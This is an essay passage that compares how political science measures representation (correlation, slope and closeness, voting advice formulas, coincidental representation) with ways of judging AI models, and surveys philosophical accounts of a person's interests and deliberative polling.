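About sixty years before anyone polled a language model, political scientists began judging representation by comparing voters' opinions with politicians'. Because they studied legislators, they could also compare what constituents wanted with votes on actual laws, which is stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of answers. They still found it hard to say what a match meant. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring Representation*, describe the literature's findings as "quite divergent".

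The pioneering study was Miller and Stokes's *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963). After the 1958 election, interviewers questioned members of Congress, their opponents and samples of constituents in 116 districts. For each of three subjects, Miller and Stokes ranked the districts by average opinion and the members by their House votes, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was about 0.3 for social welfare, −0.09 for foreign affairs and 0.57 for the civil rights of black Americans.

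Miller and Stokes pointed out that a member who comes from an area will probably share its dominant values, even if no voter ever chose the member for that reason. Matching answers is therefore not enough to show that members obeyed their districts on civil rights and ignored them on foreign affairs. Miller and Stokes set three conditions for saying that a district controls its member: the member must vote according to their own views or their perception of the district's views, those views or perceptions must match what the district thinks, and voters must take candidates' policies into account.

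The last condition was the hardest to confirm. 46% of those who voted had read or heard nothing about either candidate, and only about 3% of people's comments on the candidates concerned legislation. Yet most members believed that their records affected their chances, and occasionally they were right. In Arkansas, Brooks Hays lost to a write-in candidate after acting as a go-between in the Little Rock school crisis, because voters thought he was too moderate on civil rights. Other southern members may have voted as their districts wished to avoid being defeated too, in which case their voters had no reason to notice them. A member's votes can therefore match a district's views either because the member shares those views or because the member fears defeat.

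### Correlation, closeness and responsiveness

A correlation is also an odd measure of representation. Christopher Achen argued in 1978 that correlations are "virtually uninterpretable within the framework of democratic theory", a remark that Matsusaka (2025) quotes in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*. At least two other quantities matter. *Closeness* is how far the legislator's position is from the constituents' position. *Responsiveness*, as these studies use the word, is the slope b in

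legislator's position = a + b × constituents' position + error.

Suppose the average opinions in three districts, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 40, 50 and 60. Three possible sets of legislators would score as follows:

| Legislators' positions | Correlation | Slope | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 48, 50, 52 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 51, 48, 51 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |

The legislators in the top row have a perfect correlation and a perfect slope, but each is 30 points away from their district. Those in the bottom row are much closer to what their constituents want, even though they don't respond to differences between districts.

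The correlation also depends on how much districts differ. Suppose each legislator's position equals the district's opinion plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is about 0.71 if district opinions have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.29 if they have a standard deviation of 3. The slope and the typical gap are the same in both cases. Some of the contrast that Miller and Stokes found between civil rights and welfare could therefore reflect greater disagreement between districts over civil rights.

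Real votes show the same problem. Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with their districts' votes in later referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random voting. They did so in 79.6% of votes on laws that the public upheld and 48.8% of votes on laws it repealed. Yet the slope was larger for the repealed laws (3.20 against 2.69), so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that legislators represented their districts better on those laws.

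Matsusaka prefers to measure how close policy is to what citizens want, rather than whether it responds when their views change. In one example, two states have a minimum wage of $11. Citizens of the first used to want $10 and now want $11, so their government matches their views exactly by doing nothing. Citizens of the second used to want $8 and now want $9, and their government raises the wage to $12. That government has responded perfectly, but the wage is still $3 more than its citizens want.

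An opinion match measures how close a model's answers are to a group's. A model that gives every group the same answers may still score well with all of them if the groups don't differ much, even though the slope of its answers against theirs is zero. The models that exaggerated differences between groups have the opposite fault, a slope greater than 1.

### How a formula can choose a party

Voting advice applications apply this kind of matching to individual voters. These are websites on which a user responds to a list of policy statements, and the site ranks parties by how well their responses fit. Suppose a user answers four statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

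| Statement | User | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Exact agreements | | 2 | 0 |
| Total distance | | 8 | 4 |

A site that counts exact agreements recommends party A, which takes the opposite view on half the statements. A site that adds up distances recommends party B, which never quite agrees with the user but is always on the same side. Neither formula is simply a mistake. If the user cares four times as much about the first two statements as about the others, party A also wins on distance, with a total of 8 against party B's 10. Party A wins by either formula if the site's designers leave out the last two statements.

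In *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the advice that the Dutch site StemWijzer gave users during the 2010 election campaign. They found that a large majority would have received different advice under a different matching formula.

Researchers who test whether a model can predict individuals face the same choice. Park and colleagues counted exact agreements, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. If A and B were models predicting the user's answers, the first method would rank A higher, while the second method and the Wasserstein score, which both depend on distance, would rank B higher.

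### A moderate with no moderate views

Both formulas at least compare positions one statement at a time. Many studies of legislators instead reduce each person's opinions to a single left-right score and compare the scores. Broockman (2016), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, gives the example of a voter who wants open borders and also wants to bar gay people from teaching in public schools. On a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 7 (furthest right), we could put those views at 1 and 7, which average 4. A politician at 4 on both issues has the same average, so the voter and the politician look like a perfect match, even though they are three points apart on each issue and the voter would get neither policy.

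The same arithmetic can make a faithful representative look extreme. Broockman's dissertation, *Public Opinion and Political Representation* (2015), describes a district of five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues, though not the same three, and three of the five voters are liberal on each issue. A legislator who votes with the majority on every issue casts five liberal votes and scores 1.0, while every voter scores 0.6. The legislator would have to vote against the majority on two issues to match the voters' score.

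Broockman also surveyed Americans on twelve issues, offering seven concrete policies on each. When 515 of them answered again two months later, their two answers on the same issue had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. This suggests that people have fairly stable views on particular issues, which a single score can't summarise. People with middling scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. On a typical issue, about 45% of people chose a policy further left or right than the parties' usual positions. In a smaller survey that wasn't designed to be representative, state legislators chose such policies slightly less often.

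Political scientists still disagree about how many apparent moderates are like Broockman's voter. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, found that most people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers are genuine centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that the method behind this result assumes that a left–right score summarises people's views well unless they answer at random or belong to one distinctive cluster. However common each type of voter is, a middling score can't distinguish a centrist from someone with strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others.

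OpinionQA avoids this error because it scores each question before averaging. Tests that place a model at a point between left and right are still subject to it, because a model and a person at the same point could disagree on every question.

### Agreement by coincidence

A representative might match a voter on every issue while following somebody else. The political scientist Peter Enns called this *coincidental representation* in 2015, in a dispute with Martin Gilens over who influences American policy. Gilens had collected polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Proposals with more support were more likely to be adopted, whether Gilens measured support among people on low, middle or high incomes. But support among middle earners and support among high earners had a correlation of 0.94, as Enns (2026) notes in *How a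 Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*. A government that listened only to high earners would therefore usually please middle earners too.

Gilens tried to separate the groups' influence by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. On these, policy seemed to follow high earners and to be almost unrelated to what everyone else wanted. Enns objected that even then, following either group could lead to the same policy. Suppose 70% of high earners and 55% of middle earners want new roads, while 45% of high earners and 30% of middle earners want a new tariff. The groups are 15 points apart on each proposal, but a government that can do only one would build the roads whichever group it followed. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens replied that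 outcomes match middle earners' preferences too rarely to conclude that they are likely to be satisfied.

Enns now argues that selecting proposals by the gap between groups can itself mislead, through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Some invented figures show how:

| Proposals | Support, low earners | Support, high earners | Share adopted |
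|---|---|---|---|
| High earners keener | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| High earners keener | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Low earners keener | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Low earners keener | 70% | 50% | 34% |

Within each pair of rows, the share adopted rises by 8 points when low earners' support rises by 20. Across all four rows, low earners' support has no relationship with adoption, while high earners' support has a strong one. The government may be following only high earners, which would fit the table exactly. It could also be following only low earners, if the proposals that high earners like better are easier to pass for some other reason, such as their cost. The first explanation is simpler, but these figures can't rule out the second. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than another, and warns that failing to find unequal influence isn't evidence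 that influence is equal.

### Would the representative change if the person did?

To settle such disputes, we would need to know what the representative would have done if the person had wanted something different and nothing else had changed. This *counterfactual test* checks for the responsiveness that Pitkin's definition requires. The slope across districts is a poor substitute because it compares different legislators with different constituents. Nobody can rerun the 1958 Congress with one district's opinion reversed, so political scientists must look for indirect evidence, such as the defeat of Brooks Hays.

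This test is easy to run on a model. Suppose an AI representative has a record listing Ruth as a Republican who wants higher tariffs, and it argues for higher tariffs in 90 of 100 trial consultations. It could be relying on her answer or on her party. To find out, a researcher changes her answer to "lower" and leaves her party alone. If the AI now argues for higher tariffs in 10 trials, it is following her answer. If it still does so in 90, it may be following her party, which the researcher can check by restoring her answer and changing her party.

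An agent needs to pass this test to be responsive, but passing isn't enough to make it a good representative. The government that raised its minimum wage to $12 would pass. So would an agent that noticed Ruth's change of mind and argued for the wrong tariff, as long as its position moved in the right direction. The test is most useful alongside a measure of how close the agent's positions are to the person's on the issues it will handle.

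### Where legislators and models differ

The statistical lessons apply to models too because they don't depend on what kind of representative is answering. Miller and Stokes's point about shared values also applies. A model trained on a population's writing may resemble that population without any of its members having a say in what the model does, much as a member of Congress may resemble their district because they grew up there.

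Agreement with a legislator is still more informative than agreement with a model, because voters can remove the legislator. Miller and Stokes thought this possibility gave districts some control even when hardly anyone was paying attention. Voters can't remove a model. Its developer may lose customers, but when customers leave over price or speed, the developer doesn't learn their views on policies such as tariffs.

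Legislators also cast one vote for a whole district, so some constituents must lose. Ruth's neighbour could have a separate AI representative that argues the other way, so a low match with the district would not excuse a low match with Ruth. The two agents would still have to settle on one tariff.

Finally, people may judge a representative by more than agreement on policy. In *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025) define representation as a relationship that arises when citizens approve of how politicians communicate with them, including the reasons politicians give for their decisions. They note that scholars see a crisis of representation largely because politicians fail to act on citizens' policy views, yet surveys in Europe since 2002 show no general fall in trust in politicians. Trust is a rough measure because people can trust someone who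 serves them badly. Still, it would be worth asking Ruth whether she accepts her agent's explanation of what it did, as well as checking whether its answers match hers.

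## What are a person's interests, if not their stated opinions?

Ruth could approve of everything her agent did about tariffs and still be worse off because of it. To judge that, we need a standard of what is good for her that isn't simply her own answer. Philosophers have proposed several. The one closest to what she says uses her actual preferences, mistakes included. Others depart further, using the preferences she would have if she were better informed, or those she would endorse after examining them. The furthest uses goods such as health and security, which may be good for her whether she wants them or not.

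AI researchers face the same choice when they decide what a system should aim at, though they often don't distinguish the options clearly. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found that researchers use the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. The last column below shows what each might mean if Ruth typed "argue for higher tariffs" before a public consultation.

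| Target | The agent does | In Ruth's case, it might |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | argue for higher tariffs on everything, including plywood |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | argue for a tariff on imported cabinets |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | notice that she buys cheap imports, and argue for lower tariffs |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | find out how tariffs affect her firm before taking a side |
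| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | put her job and savings first |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | also consider what the tariff does to other people |

Most of these have supporters in AI research. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists instructions, intentions and preferences as the prominent answers. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour, aims at revealed preferences. Some researchers also try to correct for people's biases, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests might count as aiming at informed preferences. Gabriel favours values overall and treats interests mainly as a limit, meaning that AI should not harm them.

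Ruth's answer to the pollster doesn't fit neatly anywhere on this list. She wasn't instructing anyone, and Gabriel's third target is mostly about what people do, not the opinions they express. Measuring a model by how well it matches people's opinions therefore uses a standard that few people have proposed an AI should serve.

### Preferences as they are

The best reason to start from actual preferences is that the alternatives seem to let someone else decide what is good for Ruth. The economist John Harsanyi defended *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good for them. But he also accepted that people can want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would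 fail, so getting what she wants would not make her better off.

Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't avoid this problem, and many different sets of goals could also lead to the same behaviour. Ruth may buy imported shoes because she doesn't care where they come from, because she can't afford others, or because the shop sells nothing else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

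### Preferences with the mistakes removed

Harsanyi's solution, in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), was to distinguish two kinds of preference. A person's *manifest preferences* are those their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true preferences* are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If Ruth wants higher tariffs but would change her mind on learning that foreigners don't pay them, higher tariffs are her manifest preference but not her true one. The standard is still her own preferences, so Harsanyi can call a want irrational without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life.

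The philosopher Richard Brandt had a more demanding idea of what it takes to be informed. A smoker may be able to recite the risks of smoking but be unmoved by them. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. No therapist tells the person what to want. A deliberative poll is a modest practical approximation of both ideas.

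Neither account rules out strange or self-destructive aims. Gabriel mentions someone who devotes their life to counting blades of grass, even though it harms their health and friendships. If that person would still want to count grass after facing all the facts, then on both accounts counting grass is good for them. One can reply that taking people's own wants seriously means accepting this result, and that very few people would want such a life after vividly imagining the alternatives. That reply seems reasonable for grass-counting, but it is harder to accept when someone wants little because they have never had much.

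### An adviser who knows everything

Asking what a fully informed Ruth would want raises a different problem. She would not want to read a briefing on tariffs, because she would already know its contents, but the actual Ruth might benefit from reading one. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in the 1986 article *Moral Realism* by asking what the informed person would want the *actual* person to want.

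Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is an imagined version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, and who reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to step into Lonnie's place, he would want himself to want clear liquids, even though he knows how unappealing Lonnie finds them. Drinking them is therefore in Lonnie's interest.

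On this account, Lonnie needs water because of facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, not because the adviser says so. Those facts also explain the adviser's verdict. Similarly, Ruth-Plus would know how many orders the cabinet firm would lose without a tariff, what its hinges would cost with one, and how much Ruth would mind having to move for work. Those facts would determine Ruth's interest even if nobody consulted such an adviser.

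Railton's question also allows for wants that a person would rather not have. A smoker may understand the risks, still want a cigarette and wish that they didn't. On reflection, the smoker would endorse that wish, but an account that only considers what they would want with more information could leave it out. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) suggests a way to study something similar, by asking people about choices they made according to their values. It uses "values" to mean the criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else. Ruth might mention staying near her parents, which wouldn't have come up in a question about tariffs.

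Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of idealisation to AI in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together, and that it should act where those wishes agree. This goes well beyond Railton's account because it changes people's characters as well as their knowledge, and does so for everyone at once. Railton was also only defining a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky was proposing how an AI should act, so a mistake in working out what people would want could do direct harm.

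### Could one person know all that?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. An adviser comparing different lives seems to need to know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions may not be enough. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can read about it at length and still not know whether they would like it. But an adviser who remembers other lives can't experience some lives as the people living them do. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, for example, is not knowing what other lives offer. The adviser could forget each life before living the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is far from clear that someone with such a jumble of memories would be a good judge of those lives.

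Connie Rosati added the objection that no single personality may be capable of appreciating every kind of life. New experiences change people, and the temperament that lets someone appreciate a quiet life may prevent them from appreciating an adventurous one. An adviser who could appreciate every kind of life would be so unlike Ruth that she could fairly ask why the adviser's advice should count as her own.

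Railton anticipated some of this. We are often confident about how a small change in someone's beliefs would affect what they want. For example, Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change in beliefs is a series of small ones, so we might work our way up to the fully informed adviser step by step. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if". Survey research gives some reason to think the order does matter, because the considerations people meet first can change their answers. If two routes to full information left Ruth with different preferences, Railton's account would need a reason to prefer one route.

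A better reply is that the adviser doesn't need to know everything. To decide whether a tariff on cabinets is good for Ruth, it needs to know about her job, her bills and her attachment to the town, but not what it is like to be a nun. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strong against using full information to define the best possible life, but much weaker against using it to correct a particular mistake. Railton's method is therefore still useful for correcting such mistakes. This reply is less helpful in defending Yudkowsky's proposal, which changes almost everything about people before asking what they want.

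### Is there a true preference under the errors?

Economists use a similar idea, which they call *preference purification*, to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have such error-free preferences. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether a student already had the mug, but that doesn't tell us which figure is the mistake.

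Infante and colleagues think purification assumes that people have an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test this assumption, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But he cannot calculate how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front. If he gives in to it, he has made no error of reasoning. So removing all of Joe's errors may not reveal what Joe "really" prefers.

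Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, offers the best reply on behalf of purification, and then a reason why it still falls short. Nobody needs to believe in a hidden agent. A purified preference can simply be the one a person ought to have, given their underlying desires and the requirements of rationality. The trouble is that these may not single out one preference. Thoma's example is a choice between three flats:

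| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

Someone choosing between three flats might prefer D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because E is larger still and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences form a circle, which standard theories of rational choice forbid. Reversing any one of them removes the circle, but each reversal puts a different flat first. Reversing the first preference gives the ranking C, E, D; reversing the second gives D, C, E; and reversing the third gives E, D, C. Rationality requires the person to break the circle somewhere but doesn't determine where, so until they do, there may be no fact about which flat they truly prefer.

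We can still say some things about a person's interests. Infante and colleagues accept that someone buying electricity from competing suppliers wants to pay less for the same amount, so choosing the more expensive supplier is a mistake. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person. Suppose Ruth has no settled view of how much more she would pay for goods to keep the town's factories. Her informed preferences may still rule out a tariff on plywood that would hurt her firm and help nobody she cares about, while leaving open how high the tariff on cabinets should be. An AI representative that stated a precise "true preference" for her on the cabinet tariff would be making it up.

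### Wanting only what one can get

People may stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster, writing in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, called this *adaptive preference formation*. It is the main argument against taking stated wants at face value, because those who have the least may say they lack little. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in better circumstances. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. If a model had perfectly matched their survey answers from before the programme, its answers would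 have shown no complaint.

Not every change of this kind is suspect. People also learn from experience, and a Stoic may deliberately train themselves to want less. Elster separates adaptation from these by how it happens, since it goes on behind a person's back, and suggests a test. Let P₁ mean "strictly preferred when the first set of options is available" and P₂ the same for a second set. A person's preferences pass if there are no two options x and y for which

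x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A narrower set of options may make someone indifferent between two things, but it shouldn't reverse their ranking of them. Suppose Ruth would rather be a manager than a bookkeeper while both jobs are open to her. Her firm then requires managers to have a degree, which she lacks. By this standard, she may come to regard the jobs as equally good, but she fails if she now says she would prefer bookkeeping even if she had the choice.

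She might, however, have noticed how late the managers work. To tell learning from adaptation, Elster looks at whether the preference changes back when the circumstances do. If the firm drops its rule and Ruth immediately wants to be a manager again, she had probably adapted to the rule. If she still prefers bookkeeping, she probably learned something. This test requires knowing what she wanted under at least two sets of circumstances, and a single poll covers only one.

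Defenders of informed preferences can reply that Nussbaum's example supports their view, because the women wanted more once they learned that more was possible. This is a good reply when the problem is ignorance, but it is less convincing when someone knows how others live and has come to believe that such a life isn't for people like them. Railton's adviser starts from the actual person's psychology, so if low expectations have shaped it deeply enough, the adviser may want little for that person too.

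Measuring people's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem either. Elster imagines that industrialisation gave British workers new opportunities and, with them, ambitions it couldn't satisfy, so they became less content. By that measure, they should have stayed as they were. Their preferences don't decide the question, because the old way of life was better by their earlier preferences and the new one by their later ones. Elster concludes that it can be worth losing some contentment to gain wants that are more one's own.

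We should be cautious about concluding that other people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances. A woman who tells an interviewer that her low wage is fair may have adapted to it, or she may think she would lose her job if she complained. In the second case, her preferences haven't adapted, but her answer misrepresents them.

### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

Nussbaum and Sen respond to adaptive preferences by looking at what people are able to do and be. Gabriel's examples of such objective goods are health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. This approach gives a simple explanation of why clean water was good for the villagers before they demanded it.

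Harsanyi would object that nobody has shown why something should be good for a person who would never want it, however well informed. Lists of objective goods also tend to reflect the people who write them. Gabriel replies that people disagree much less about the core of human well-being than about what is worth pursuing in general, and that measures based on such goods have gained some acceptance across cultures. That is plausible for severe deprivation, but it helps less with Ruth, who has food, shelter and an education. The list includes both the income she loses to tariffs and the relationships she would lose if the firm closed and she had to leave town, but it gives no way to weigh one against the other, so we have to go back to what matters to her.

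Objective goods therefore seem to provide a fairly reliable minimum, and when a person falls below it, their satisfaction shouldn't reassure us. Above that minimum, informed preferences seem to be a better guide to the person's interests. Even if we are sure that someone's wants don't match their interests, we still have to ask whether anyone may override those wants, which is the question of paternalism.

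### Political opinions are often about other people

Ruth's opinion on tariffs, which we have so far treated as a good or bad guide to what benefits her, may not be about her own benefit at all. She might favour tariffs because she thinks it unjust for American firms to compete with companies that underpay their workers, even though she expects tariffs to leave her worse off. Her reasoning would contain no mistake, and learning more about her household budget need not change her mind.

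Sen and Williams illustrate the difference with Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. Only the first preference is about Mr A's own life. Thoma similarly argues that people's choices don't reflect their own interests when they act altruistically. Most political opinions are at least partly about other people's lives, like Mr A's preference about Ms B, because laws apply to everybody.

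People's opinions can be a poor guide to their own interests when they hold those opinions for someone else's sake. Suppose a tariff would bring Ruth $500 a year and cost her sister $800, but her sister supports it to help Ruth. A poll of the two would find unanimous support, even though together they would lose $300 a year. A researcher who took the sister's answer as a sign of her interests would put her among those who gain, which counts Ruth's gain twice and leaves out the sister's loss.

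It is clearer to say that the sister's financial interest and her political aim conflict, and that she has chosen between them, than to say that the tariff is in her interest because she wants to help Ruth. The word "interest" is often used in that broader sense, and an agent acting for her certainly ought to know that she wants to help Ruth. But if everything a person cares about counts as their interest, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their interests for someone else, which people plainly do.

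Harsanyi held that society should disregard preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are the person's true preferences. If Ruth wanted tariffs purely to make foreign workers suffer, Harsanyi would give that wish no weight in deciding what is best for everyone. This limits what others owe her, even if she is right about what she wants.

### Standards for the job

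In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that looking for the right preferences to match is a mistake. People's preferences change, conflict from one context to another and often can't be put on a single scale, so it is unclear what it would mean for a system to match them. They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in how it behaves should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the standards for a good assistant, much as a good accountant follows professional standards and doesn't just guess what each client would like to hear.

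The importance of matching opinions would then depend on the model's role. If a polling company uses a model to estimate how Republicans will answer a question, the model needs to match their answers. If Ruth asks an assistant to explain tariffs, the explanation should presumably be accurate and fair, and an assistant that simply repeated her party's views wouldn't achieve that. An AI representative might have to consult her when her wishes are unclear, warn her when a position could cost her money, stay within the authority she gave it and tell her afterwards what it did.

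This still requires a theory of interests. The standards for a lawyer or a doctor refer to what is good for the client or patient, and the standards for an AI representative would probably have to do the same. People's views on the standards are also opinions, which may be uninformed or adapted to what they think they can get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a finished argument, and these questions remain open.

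Still, an agent can use standards of this kind to decide what to do when Ruth's interest is uncertain, such as asking her. None of the theories of interest provides that guidance by itself. People may also find it easier to agree on standards than on policies. Ruth and an importer will probably never agree about tariffs, but both could accept a rule that neither of their agents may invent figures. Deciding who else has to agree would be harder, because a tariff on cabinets also affects the workers abroad who make them and can't vote in Michigan.

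## How do people's opinions change when they deliberate?

If Ruth's interests depend partly on what she would want with better information, we can learn something about them by giving people like her that information and asking what they want. In 1988, the political scientist James Fishkin proposed doing this with a *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, study and discuss the subject, and then answer the survey again. Unlike Bartels's and Althaus's estimates of informed opinion, a deliberative poll measures the same people's opinions before and after they learn more.

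Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers draw a random sample and survey it, as in any other poll.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee, whose members disagree with one another, has checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
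4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of competing experts, with all the other groups present.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions.

Participants don't vote or try to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Fishkin and colleagues include discussion because, in earlier polls that tested each part of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But information alone can change opinions on some subjects, as short written summaries did in Alfaro, Chen and Chor's experiments on trade.

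### Paying for wind power in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas required electricity companies to consider their customers' preferences when planning how to meet future demand. Most customers had hardly thought about the subject. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) point out in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* that one of Converse's central questions on non-attitudes was about electric power. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls, each with 170 to 232 participants.

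Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay something extra for renewable energy, such as wind and solar power, rose from 52% to 84%. The sums were small. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, report that the median went from between $1 and $5 a month, depending on the company, to between $1.50 and $6.50. The change in Houston may have been larger. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), most participants there would pay nothing extra beforehand, and most would pay at least $6.50 afterwards. (The two accounts don't quite agree, because a majority unwilling to pay anything would make Houston's first median zero.)

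Yet in many of the polls, fewer people wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first after the discussions than before. More than half had wanted this at the start. The share who put energy efficiency first rose in every poll. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions, think participants had realised that renewables could not yet meet all of a company's needs and that saving energy was cheap. So after deliberating, Texans looked keener on renewables on one question and less keen on another.

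These polls had no control groups, though Luskin and colleagues reasonably argue that nothing in the news at the time was likely to have changed people's minds about electricity. A bigger worry is that fewer than 10% of the people the pollsters originally tried to reach took part. Participants and people who were interviewed but stayed at home had significantly different policy attitudes on only 6% of questions, about what one would expect by chance. But participants may still have been more open to persuasion.

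### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed America in One Room, a long weekend of deliberation in Dallas. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of one party had chosen 0 and at least 15% of the other had chosen 10, and most people in each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme group.

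The gap between the parties narrowed on 22 of the 26. The table gives some of the average ratings before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
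| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 to 7.94 | 3.49 to 2.96 | 4.59 to 4.98 |

The parties usually came closer together. On all five of these proposals, both parties' average ratings moved in the same direction. On the first four, the party that moved further was moving towards the other, so the gap narrowed. On the Green New Deal, Republicans' average was already much lower and fell slightly more than Democrats' did, so the gap widened. Republicans changed most on immigration, and Democrats on expensive economic programmes. In the result closest to Ruth's question, Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries that excluded China, rose from 23% to 62%.

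People who started at 0 or 10 also moved a long way. Republicans who had given a 10 to making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return gave it an average of 6.6 afterwards. On all 26 proposals, the two extremes converged significantly more among participants than in the control group. Some convergence would happen in both groups even without deliberation, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards and some of them were there by chance.

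### Chatbots in four countries

Meta, the owner of Facebook, used the method in its October 2023 Community Forum to find out what principles should guide AI chatbots. The forum brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the question in small groups by video. Software ran the groups, managing the queue to speak, encouraging quiet members and intervening when people were uncivil. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups.

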